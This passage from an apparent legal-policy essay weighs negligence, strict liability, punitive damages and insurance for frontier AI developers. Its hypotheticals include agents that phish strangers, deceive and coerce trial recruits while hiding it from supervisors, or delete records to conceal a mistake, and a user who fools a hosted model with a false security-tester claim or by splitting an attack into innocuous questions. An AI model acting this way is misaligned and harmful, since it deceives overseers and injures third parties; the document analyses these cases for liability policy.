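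That is right, but negligence is also poorly targeted. It spares the developer $2 million in expected damages whether the outside benefits are worth $2 million or nothing. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, calls this "a poorly targeted implicit subsidy" and argues that developers can often make a model much safer without making it much less useful. If so, strict liability would mostly push them to make those safety improvements. The choice between the two rules depends partly on whether the benefits that developers can't charge for are larger than the harm they don't pay for, and nobody seems to have measured either.

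The answer probably varies by capability. Good answers about medicine help many people, while few people have a legitimate use for a model that designs new pathogens. That is a reason to apply strict liability narrowly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favors applying it only to a small set of catastrophic accidents and limiting how much the developer owes. Strict liability also doesn't have to replace negligence. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill that would add strict liability for frontier developers and leave existing claims in place.

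Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can clearly separate abnormally dangerous models from the rest. A model that attacks a power grid on its own seems abnormally dangerous, but one that finds flaws in sophisticated code is harder to classify because it also helps the people defending the grid. A legislature could avoid some of this difficulty by basing the rule on the size of the harm instead of on what the model can do, though such a rule would still discourage some useful releases.

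### What courts can judge

Weil also doubts that courts can say what reasonable care means when nobody knows how to make very capable models reliably safe. Weil therefore expects courts to ask only whether the developer used well-established methods. If they do, a developer that has used those methods gains nothing by looking for better ones.

Suppose a $500,000 research project would cut the chance of the $100 million accident from 2% to 1%, and no court would call a developer careless for skipping it. The project would prevent $1 million of expected harm, twice its cost. Under strict liability, the developer would fund the project because it would otherwise have to pay for that harm. Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing either way, so the project would save it no money. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the example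 of a construction firm that might replace an old crane if it had to pay for every accident, but might keep it under negligence because a victim would struggle to prove that the firm needed a new one.

Ramakrishnan accepts that victims may have trouble proving carelessness, but would solve this within negligence law. If a model behaves in a way that would clearly be wrongful in a person, the jury could infer carelessness from the behavior alone. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. In an example from Weil, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent decides to steal strangers' identities with phishing emails. Under current law, the victims may have to name a specific precaution that would have prevented this, but Ramakrishnan's proposal could let them get to a jury without naming one. The proposal would not lead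 a developer to fund the $500,000 research project, though, because a developer that used every established method could still persuade the jury that it had been careful.

Strict liability is also simpler to apply, because the court doesn't have to decide whether the developer took enough care, although it must still decide causation. Ramakrishnan suspects that when the evidence of causation is unclear, judges would still consider how careless the developer had been without saying so, or would dismiss more cases. Ramakrishnan admits that the second possibility is speculative, but it would leave some victims worse off under a rule that is supposed to favor them.

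Developers may also avoid studying their own models, because the results can be used as evidence against them. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would not remove this incentive. A plaintiff would no longer need to prove that the developer knew of the danger, but that knowledge would still matter for punitive damages. Evidence that the model can cause the harm would also become more damaging to the developer, because a plaintiff who proved causation would win. Negligence seems to have an advantage here, since the developer can show its tests to the jury as proof of care. But Ramakrishnan thinks the incentive to avoid testing is strong enough under either rule that governments need to regulate as well.

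### Can releasing a model be negligent in itself?

Courts tend to ask narrow questions when deciding whether someone was careless. If someone driving an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding. It doesn't ask whether the trip was worth the risk, or whether a lighter car would have been safer for other people. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether the company followed known safety practices but not whether it should have built such a model at all, given how little anyone knew about controlling it.

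Ramakrishnan disagrees. Releasing a model despite a serious risk can itself be careless, and courts have applied this reasoning to other products. In 2014 Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Judges don't treat pointless car trips as careless because nearly everyone thinks they are acceptable, but Ramakrishnan sees no such tolerance for releasing a model that is dangerous because its behavior is hard to predict. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer defended dangerous misaligned behavior by calling it impossible to predict or prevent. The companies argue that they took reasonable precautions.

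Ramakrishnan is persuasive about extreme cases. A developer that released a model it knew to be uncontrollable would struggle in front of a jury. But the Pennsylvania rule is about drugs that *nobody* should take, and most disputed releases will look more like the $2 million example, where the model is useful, the developer took sensible precautions and the harm slightly outweighs the benefit. Weil's argument holds for these cases, because to find such a release negligent, a jury would have to add up the model's benefits to everyone and compare them with a risk that experts disagree about. Courts are even less likely to decide that a developer should have run 10,000 copies of an agent instead of a million.

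### Objections to relying on tort law at all

Ball and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier are wary of tort liability in general, so most of their objections apply to negligence as well as to strict liability. In the Hyperdimensional essay, Ball warns that lawsuits could end the dynamism that made software the main source of American growth for two decades. Even a modest duty of care might expand, because limits on liability tend to erode. Judges and scholars created strict product liability largely without any legislature voting for it. Ball also compares tort suits to a casino where a few lucky people win large settlements.

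Judges have not always moved in the direction Ball fears. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how claims over design and warnings later shifted back toward negligence. Outcomes also depend less on luck when a jury doesn't have to decide what was reasonable, so the casino comparison may be a stronger objection to negligence than to strict liability.

Under Ball's most original alternative, AI systems would negotiate contracts on behalf of businesses and developers, and in exchange developers would be shielded from tort suits. That could work well for the clinic and its software supplier. The contracts could also include compensation for outsiders, but neither side has much reason to bargain hard for a patient who isn't part of the negotiation, so legislators would have to set the minimum. Ball doesn't expect the system to cover catastrophes, and says the riskiest option for the industry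 is simply to defend the status quo.

In AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), Frazier argues that it is too early for liability because norms for AI are still forming and judges without technical expertise could shape the technology in ways nobody intended. Different rules in each state would also be hardest on small developers, which can't afford large compliance teams.

Weil agrees that officials know little about managing AI risk, but sees this as a reason to prefer liability over detailed regulation. Nobody has to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is, because developers pay only for harm that occurs. Frazier's point about judges is a good objection to negligence, which requires them to assess safety practices, but a weaker one to strict liability. Weil also claims that strict liability avoids conflicting state rules, since it has no compliance requirements that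 could differ. This is only partly true. If one state adopted strict liability and its neighbor kept negligence, a careful developer would have to pay for an accident in the first state but not for the same accident in the second.

### Is frontier AI development abnormally dangerous?

A legislature can make developers strictly liable by passing a law. A court would have to treat frontier development as an abnormally dangerous activity, and the two Restatements describe that category differently. The Second lists six factors for a judge to weigh:

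- how high the risk is
- how serious the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care can remove the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether it suits the place where it happens
- whether its value to the community outweighs its dangers

The Restatement (Third) of Torts keeps only two requirements for strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities: the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even with reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

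The seriousness of the possible harm is the easiest factor to establish. California and New York already require frontier developers to disclose their precautions against catastrophic misuse, and companies publicly acknowledge the danger. The likelihood of harm is disputed. The intrusions that developers disclosed in 2026 show that models can act outside their makers' control, but they fall short of showing a highly significant risk of physical harm. The location factor matters little for software that runs in one state and does damage in another.

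People also disagree about whether reasonable care removes the danger. Henson argues that developers don't know what their models can do, which suggests that care doesn't remove it. A developer would point to testing, safeguards and gradual release. This question overlaps with the dispute over negligence. If a careful company would sometimes refuse to release a model at all, as Ramakrishnan argues, then reasonable care removes more of the risk, which weakens the case for calling the activity abnormally dangerous.

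Common usage may decide whether developers face strict liability, because the Third Restatement never treats a common activity as abnormally dangerous. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that only a few firms develop frontier systems, which makes the activity look uncommon. But the Third Restatement also counts a pervasive activity as common, even if only one company carries it on. Shavell gives the example of a gas company whose pipes run all through a town. A developer could make the same argument about a model that people use in every office. Courts have interpreted common usage generously, and some have found that it includes operating a dam, transporting hazardous substances and displaying fireworks. Ramakrishnan expects the plaintiffs' position to weaken as more companies learn to build dangerous models.

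Shavell thinks courts should drop the requirement that an activity be uncommon. An activity dangerous enough for strict liability when one person does it is just as dangerous when each of a thousand people does it, and the total harm is greater. According to Shavell, the advisers who drafted the first Restatement in 1938 came up with the requirement, which seems to have no basis in earlier law and which no other country appears to use. One defense, which Shavell rejects, is that strict liability should cover only one-sided risks, not risks that people impose on each other, as drivers do. Even if that were right, it would not help AI developers much, because the patient in the clinic imposes no comparable risk on the company that trained the model.

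Social value raises the same issue as the benefits a developer can't charge for. Under the Second Restatement, a developer can argue that medical and scientific uses outweigh the danger. Calo predicts that courts will spare AI makers if they find AI useful, which fits this factor. The Third Restatement leaves out social value, so a developer with a very valuable but rare technology would be better off in a state that follows the Second. A developer whose technology is widespread would prefer the Third.

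Under current doctrine, most courts would probably not add frontier AI development to the list of activities subject to strict liability, partly because they are reluctant to impose it on sellers of dangerous objects. Ramakrishnan cites the Restatement's comment on guns, which attributes the danger to their improper use rather than their sale. The comparison is weaker for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because customers only send it requests and the developer can switch it off.

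### How voluntary standards become evidence of reasonable care

In a negligence case, the jury's view of what a careful developer would have done depends heavily on industry practice. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts usually treat a failure to follow safety standards, customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a baseline forming around risk analysis, outside audits and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

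Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, may already carry some legal weight. A plaintiff's expert could show the jury a practice that the guide recommends, explain that the developer skipped it and argue that it would have prevented the injury. The developer could answer that the practice was too expensive or did not suit its model.

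Following the rest of the industry is not a complete defense. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case that Learned Hand decided 15 years before the barge case. The court found a tugboat's owner negligent because the tug had no working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost. In the example of the $100 million accident, a developer that took no precautions could be negligent even if its competitors took none either, because spending $1 million would have prevented $3 million of expected harm. Conversely, if every competitor paid for full precautions, a jury might blame a developer that took only basic ones, even though those were enough under the Hand formula.

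A company's own safety framework can be used in a similar way. These documents typically describe the dangers a company tests for and the safeguards it will apply before release, so they can help a plaintiff show that the company foresaw a danger and thought a precaution practical. If the company then skipped the precaution, the document is evidence against it, though a promise to do more than reasonable care requires does not automatically become the legal standard. A company that kept its promises can use the same document in its defense.

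The parents in *Raine* allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week to beat a Google launch, according to Ramakrishnan. OpenAI answered that the model had passed thorough testing, including on users' mental health, and pointed to the safety scorecard it publishes. A jury could accept that the tests took place and still decide that a careful company would have spent longer on them.

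The more specific a company's framework is, the easier it is for plaintiffs to find something the company failed to do. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to keep the wording vague. Frontier developers can't avoid this risk by publishing nothing, because of the California and New York disclosure laws.

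## What if the harm exceeds what the developer can pay?

Strict liability gives a developer the right incentives only if it can pay for the harm it causes. A company that can't pay all the damages a court might award is judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such a company treats any judgment larger than its assets as if it were equal to them.

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion plans to release a model that has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the developer can't lose more than its $50 billion, so its expected liability is only $50 million. Now suppose a $200 million precaution would halve the risk. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so it is well worth buying. But it would save the developer only $25 million in expected liability, so the developer skips it.

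For the same reason, the developer releases the model if doing so would earn $300 million, even though the expected harm is $1 billion. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Weil adds in Noema that a company facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets. This developer would lose the same amount in a $60 billion disaster as in a $1 trillion one.

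Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence, because reasonable care removes liability completely instead of just making it less likely. Suppose the developer is worth $300 billion and a court would call it careless to skip the $200 million precaution. Under negligence, the precaution saves the developer its whole expected liability of $300 million. Under strict liability it saves only half, $150 million, so the developer doesn't buy it. A developer worth $50 billion skips the precaution under both rules.

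MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, reached the opposite result for precautions that cost money instead of effort. A company that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on safety anyway, so safety is effectively cheaper. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that this matters less when an accident is unlikely. In the example, the effect lowers the effective price of a $200 million precaution by only about $100,000, so Shavell's original result is probably the better guide to rare catastrophes.

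### Charging developers for near misses

Weil proposes using smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse to collect the damages a developer couldn't pay after a catastrophe. In Weil's main example, an AI agent has to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm and sue. The developer can pay that $10 million, but when it released a model that would deceive people, it could not have been confident that the harm would be limited to a drug trial. If the jury finds that the release carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm was $2 billion. Divided among the hundred participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

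This calculation makes the developer pay for the whole risk only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. In the example of the $50 billion developer, ordinary damages leave $950 million of the expected harm unpaid. If the model has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident, the punitive award has to be $9.5 billion for the developer to expect to pay that $950 million. The $200 million precaution would then save the developer $500 million, so the developer would buy it. If the chance is only 1%, the award has to be $95 billion, which the developer can't pay either.

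An award that large would still have some effect, because the developer would face a 1% chance of losing everything it has. But the effect on safety depends on which risks the precaution reduces. If it halves the chance of the catastrophe but not of the warning incident, the necessary award falls from $95 billion to $47.5 billion. The developer would lose nearly all its money under either award, so the precaution saves it only about $50 million, and the developer skips the precaution. If the precaution halves both chances, it saves the developer $275 million, and the developer buys it.

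Weil gives a general formula for one plaintiff's punitive award in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A).

N is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for. C_P is the plaintiff's own loss, and C_T is the total harm the developer should have expected of the kind it could pay for. If a $10 million incident had a 10% chance, C_T is $1 million. The plaintiffs' losses are ten times that, so together they receive ten times N. But Weil also suggests estimating C_T from the harm the model actually did, which would make C_T $10 million and reduce the award to $950 million. The developer would then expect to pay only $95 million, and most of the original problem would return.

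The last fraction adjusts the award for how closely the injury is connected to the catastrophe. E_P is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. E_A is the average for all payable injuries. A jury can infer little about catastrophic risk from an agent that deletes a clinic's records because it confused two folders, but more from one that deletes them to conceal an earlier mistake.

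The jury would have to estimate the catastrophic risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it before release. Weil proposes that experts use tests of the model to estimate, for each route to catastrophe, the chance that the model could carry it out and the chance that it would do so if it could. In an interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he said the scheme could still work if juries made large errors, as long as they didn't consistently lean one way. That may be too optimistic. If one expert puts the risk at 0.2% and another at 0.02%, the developer has to guess whether a jury will award $2 billion or $200 million in the drug trial case.

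### Legal limits on punitive damages

Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, so a developer that was careless, or was careful but strictly liable, would not owe them. Weil argues that this requirement makes little sense if the purpose is deterrence, but doubts that courts will drop it. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a similar argument decades ago, and courts did not adopt it. Many people also see punitive damages as a way for society to express disapproval, which is hard to justify against a company that behaved reasonably. A state legislature could remove the requirement.

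A statute cannot remove the constitutional limits on punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards would satisfy due process if they were ten or more times the compensatory damages. Weil's award in the drug trial case is 200 times the compensation. At a ratio of nine to one, the participants would share $90 million in punitive damages instead of $2 billion. Weil notes that some precedents support higher ratios and suggests that a statute could help by giving companies fair notice of what they might owe. Even so, a developer ordered to pay $9.5 billion over a $10 million injury would have strong grounds for appeal.

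Weil accepts that the scheme would also work badly if warning incidents were not reasonably likely, or if developers fixed the causes of small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. The prospect of paying for an incident changes developers' behavior even if no incident occurs. The intrusions that developers disclosed in 2026 suggest that current AI models fail in visible, limited ways. But a more capable model might hide its intentions better, and then the first visible failure could be the catastrophe.

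### Compulsory insurance

A developer has little reason to insure itself fully against a catastrophe. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a $1 trillion policy in the example would cost $1 billion, and $950 million of that would pay for harm the developer would never have had to cover. Legislators can require insurance anyway, as most states do for drivers. If the insurer cut the premium to $500 million for a developer that took the $200 million precaution, the developer would take the precaution. It also wouldn't release a model that earned less than the combined cost of the premium and the precaution.

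Weil wants the required coverage to increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, and was still advocating this alongside punitive damages in a February 2026 talk announced by Harvard College (2026). A developer that could neither get insurance nor raise enough capital to cover itself could not deploy the model. Trout (2024) adds in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. A premium makes them take notice because they must pay a definite amount before any accident.

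Insurance can also make a company less careful. Shavell's 1986 paper describes a utility worth $200 million that has to buy a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. If the insurer can't tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility may spend less on training, because its own $200 million is no longer at risk. An AI insurer could easily check that an agent asks for confirmation before deleting files, but it would have more trouble finding out whether managers listen to the people who test the models.

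Shavell's 2005 paper finds that when insurers can't observe how careful companies are, it may be better to require companies to own a minimum amount of assets than to require them to buy liability insurance. An asset requirement keeps companies' own money at stake, but it excludes some companies whose activities would do more good than harm. A requirement of $1 trillion would exclude nearly every AI developer.

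*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how insurers could better judge how careful developers are. They could test an AI system on realistic tasks, hire people to attack it, and introduce faults to see whether they spread. Insurers would have to repeat the tests often, since models and their weaknesses change from month to month. Developers that gave testers more access could pay lower premiums, though wider access creates security risks.

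A test can show that one agent is more reliable than another without showing whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% or 0.001%. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists the traditional conditions for insuring a risk, including that insurers can estimate its probability and severity and that the largest possible loss is limited. An AI catastrophe meets neither condition well. In a 2024 paper, Trout points out that nuclear insurers also had too few accidents to learn from, so they modeled how accidents might happen and sent engineers to inspect plants. The precedent is useful, but engineers understand reactors much better than anyone understands frontier models.

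Even if an insurer prices a policy perfectly, it may not have enough money to pay for the largest harms. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to max out at around $10 billion. US regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so $10 billion corresponds to about 1,000 deaths. Covering the $1 trillion disaster would take a hundred such policies.

Insurers normally rely on few of their customers having accidents at the same time. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply more than 80% of the foundation models that businesses deploy, so one faulty model could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once. Insurers can pass some of this risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. These bonds are expensive and make up only about 0.5% of cyber insurance coverage.

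### How insurers have responded since 2025

Insurers initially covered many AI losses without meaning to, because their standard policies didn't mention AI. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI loss seen by late 2025.

Insurers have started to exclude harm from AI from their policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American policies, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, the broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Another removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injuries and damage from products and completed work. Trout and colleagues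 report that US regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers have filed. In July, Jergler's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) described growing interest in these exclusions.

Some insurers exclude more than the standard forms do. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion covers claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* suggests that such broad wording could backfire, because courts interpret ambiguous exclusions against the insurer.

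These exclusions make it more likely that people harmed by AI will go uncompensated. If the clinic and its software supplier both had policies with the broadest standard exclusion, the patient with the penicillin allergy could get nothing from either insurer. A small supplier might then go bankrupt, leaving the developer as the only defendant able to pay.

A few insurers now sell coverage specifically for AI. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the largest developers want billions of dollars of coverage and can afford it. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the newspaper that such coverage "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Developers have ordinary corporate policies, but must pay for anything beyond their policy limits themselves. Self-insurance can work for a wrongful death suit,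 but not for a catastrophe in which the harm exceeds everything the company owns.

Trout and colleagues think businesses using AI agents could buy billions of dollars of coverage by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. The lead author works for a company that insures AI, so the forecast may be optimistic. They also advise insurers to exclude losses from failures of the underlying model for now, to avoid thousands of simultaneous claims. This is sensible for insurers, but it excludes the losses a developer is most likely to have caused.

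### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Utilities were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could cost more than they owned and more than insurers would cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 offered them limited liability if they bought insurance. Trout and colleagues give rough figures for how it works today:

1. The operator of a reactor must have private insurance, which pays for about the first $500 million of harm.
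2. If the harm is greater, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute to a shared layer of about $13 billion. They pay after the accident, including those that had nothing to do with it.
3. The operators' liability ends there. The act commits Congress to review any larger accident and decide on further compensation, so victims depend on a political decision instead of a lawsuit.

If an AI version used the same figures, the first two layers would pay about $13.5 billion toward a $1 trillion disaster, or less than 1.4% of the harm.

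The shared layer gives every operator a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. Nuclear operators also own a mutual insurer, which requires its members to join an industry body that inspects plants. According to Trout's 2024 paper, when a utility once ignored warnings, this body took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI developers could form a similar mutual. But it would have only a handful of members, so each would have to contribute far more than a reactor operator does, and the members would be direct competitors.

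Trout (2024) proposes applying much of the nuclear liability system to AI. Developers would be strictly liable for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, and victims could not sue anyone else in the supply chain. Developers would have to buy insurance, and the law would cap what they owe. The government would handle risks that nobody can insure.

The main objection to a cap is that it is a subsidy, because someone else pays for harm above the cap. Trout answers that bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays, so a cap well above its assets, combined with compulsory insurance, makes it pay more than it does now. That is right, but the increase may not be enough to make the developer take precautions. With a $200 billion cap in the example, the premium would be $200 million. Halving the risk would save the developer $100 million, so it still wouldn't buy the $200 million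 precaution. Victims or taxpayers would bear the other $800 million of expected harm. Trout doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful and expects it mainly to reduce their activity. In this example, though, a cap above $400 billion would make the precaution worthwhile for the developer.

Trout also defends the cap by arguing that frontier AI may bring large benefits to people who don't pay for it. Trout and colleagues add that Price-Anderson has earned the government modest net revenue. That doesn't rule out a subsidy, because a company that promised to pay for rare disasters would also look profitable until the first one happened.

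Weil opposes copying the act because regulators know how to make reactors safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, and a cap would weaken developers' incentive to find out. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that damage could exceed the capped compensation, but still favor a version of the model with federal certification because the prospect of a cap could persuade developers to adopt strict safety practices voluntarily.

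Legislators would also have to decide which events count as "AI incidents." *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over that definition and over how much coverage different incidents require. The definition would matter a great deal to a victim whose claim fell just inside it, because the cap would then apply.

### When nobody is left to sue

No court can award damages after a disaster that destroys the courts or kills everyone who could bring a claim. Insurance doesn't solve this, because insurers have no reason to charge for the risk of a disaster after which nobody could make a claim. A government guarantee would also be useless if the government had collapsed.

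Punitive damages could charge a developer for some of this risk before a catastrophe happens, but the amounts quickly exceed what it could pay. Weil would make a developer that created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction pay a millionth of the value of what would be lost. At $10 million per life for eight billion people, that is $80 billion, without counting future generations. The $50 billion developer could not pay that, and it could be ordered to pay only if it had first caused a smaller accident.

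Shavell's 1986 paper discusses direct safety regulation as another response to companies that can't pay for the harm they cause. A regulator can require precautions before an accident happens, regardless of what the company is worth. But this works only if the regulator knows which precautions to require.

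## Who should pay when someone else used or changed the model?

Even when everyone agrees which precaution would have prevented a harm, more than one person or company may have been able to take it. A user may have committed a crime with the model's help, or another company may have changed the model before it caused harm. AI companies usually argue that a toolmaker shouldn't pay for what someone else does with the tool.

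### The toolmaker argument

When Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting, the company said ChatGPT was "not responsible for this terrible crime". It called ChatGPT a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, the venture capital firm a16z similarly argues that states should police harmful uses of AI and leave the national market to Congress.

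The argument works well for crowbars, because a hardware company can't tell which customers are burglars or make a crowbar that opens only its owner's doors. Making the company pay for burglaries would raise prices for honest customers and do little to deter burglars. The Fulcrum's *Who's Responsible When AI Causes Harm* summarizes the same worry about AI: if developers were liable for every use of their models, building AI in the United States would become too expensive, and the work could move to countries with weaker rules.

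The argument is weaker for a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer receives every request and can refuse it or close the account. A model can also contribute more to a crime than a crowbar does. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* recounts the British case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he intended to kill the Queen. The chatbot replied, "That's very wise." Police later arrested Chail, who had a crossbow, and the sentencing judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime.

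### When another person's act frees the developer

A careless developer is liable only for the kind of harm it could have foreseen, though it need not have foreseen the particular victim or method. Much therefore depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the Florida State shooter planned, according to Curley's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (2026). The plaintiffs could answer that the company knew some users would ask for help with violence, because it runs a safety system that looks for them. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) accepts that courts can treat failures of AI models as foreseeable in general, but adds that this doesn't settle how to divide the blame. In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate, Arnold (2023) warned that when a model's unexpected abilities lead to harm, courts may call that harm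 unforeseeable and decline to impose liability.

An intervening cause is something another person does after the defendant's mistake that helps cause the harm. A deliberate crime often frees the defendant from liability, but under the Second Restatement it doesn't if the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, if a hotel leaves its master key on the front desk and a thief uses it, the theft doesn't free the hotel from liability.

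California's supreme court took a broad view of liability for harm caused by other people in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A radio station had offered prizes to the first listeners to find a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers raced to reach him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The court upheld the verdict against the station and rejected its First Amendment defense. OpenAI could reply that the station encouraged people to race, whereas OpenAI's rules forbid violence.

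A negligent enablement claim alleges that the defendant carelessly gave someone the means or opportunity to cause harm. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk driver, where the lender is at fault because they knew, or should have known, that the driver was drunk. A developer that sells a subscription to a stranger normally has no such knowledge, but it may know a great deal once its staff have read the stranger's conversations.

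Plaintiffs sometimes claim instead that a company aided and abetted a crime, which generally requires proof that it knew about the crime. Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful* points out that it would be hard to prove a model's creator knew a terrorist group was using it. Negligence is easier to prove, because it's enough that the developer should have known. Even so, *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (2024) found many obstacles to holding developers liable for what red-teamers got models to produce, from false accusations to bomb recipes. The paper still opposed blanket immunity, partly because whether a developer is liable depends on each system's technical details.

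The component-part doctrine covers companies that supply one part of someone else's product. Under the Third Restatement, the supplier is liable if the part was defective and the defect caused the harm, or if the supplier took a substantial part in fitting it into the finished product and the combination was defective. Otherwise, the company that built the finished product is liable. A developer that sells access to a sound general-purpose model would therefore not be liable for a deployer's misuse of it, but would be liable if the model confused patient records with duplicates or if the developer's engineers had helped design the clinic's file-management service.

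### A user tricks a hosted model

Suppose a user claims to be a security tester and persuades a hosted model to help break into a hospital's network. The user locks the hospital's records and demands a ransom, and a patient is injured because their surgery is delayed.

The attacker could have prevented the harm by not attacking, but people who expect to escape the police don't worry much about lawsuits. The hospital could have secured its network better. Whether the developer should be liable depends on how the attacker tricked the model. Suppose such attacks cause $6 million of harm a year, and the developer could halve that by spending $1 million a year to check the identity of anyone who asks for help breaking into a network. A developer that skips these checks is careless, because they would prevent $3 million of harm. But the attacker might split the job into forty ordinary programming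 questions and ask them from several accounts. The developer could stop that only by refusing questions that millions of honest programmers ask, so in that case it should not be liable in negligence.

The attacker probably can't pay, even if the police find them. The developer can, but so can the company that made the attacker's laptop, so being able to pay isn't enough reason to hold a company liable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes making it a crime to knowingly bypass a model's safeguards. That would punish the right person but wouldn't compensate the victim. Arnold would make developers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The case for this is strongest when the harm far exceeds what any criminal could pay and only the developer has both money and control.

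The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rejected its own staff's advice to tell the police, not that anyone fooled the company. The shooter also registered a new account after OpenAI closed the first, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). A company that reports every alarming conversation will send the police to many harmless people, so keeping banned users out and calling the police are together a greater burden than they seem next to eight deaths. Sam Altman has apologized to the town for not reporting the account, but his apology doesn't establish that OpenAI had a legal duty to report it.

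*OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants conversations with chatbots to have the same First Amendment protection as books and video games. That protection has limits even for books. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But that publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the ruling, that it meant to help criminals, and an AI company is unlikely to concede that.

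### A deployer removes a safeguard

Suppose the developer's agent originally required confirmation before every permanent deletion. The clinic's software supplier switched this off because customers found it annoying, and the agent then deleted the allergy records.

The supplier could have prevented the harm most easily, by leaving the setting alone. The developer could have made the setting impossible to change, but other customers have good reasons to delete thousands of temporary files without approving each one. A less burdensome precaution would be for the developer to keep a backup whenever a customer turns confirmation off.

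Courts have decided similar cases about workplace machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a molding machine, and a worker's hand went through the hole. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design because the employer had substantially altered the machine. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), an employer had removed the safety guard from a meat grinder. The same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn people about the danger of using the machine without the guard.

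How much *Robinson* helps the developer depends on how the supplier removed the safeguard. Cutting a hole in a steel gate changes the product, whereas ticking a box in the developer's own settings menu is closer to using the product as designed. The developer's position is weaker still if its sales staff recommended ticking the box.

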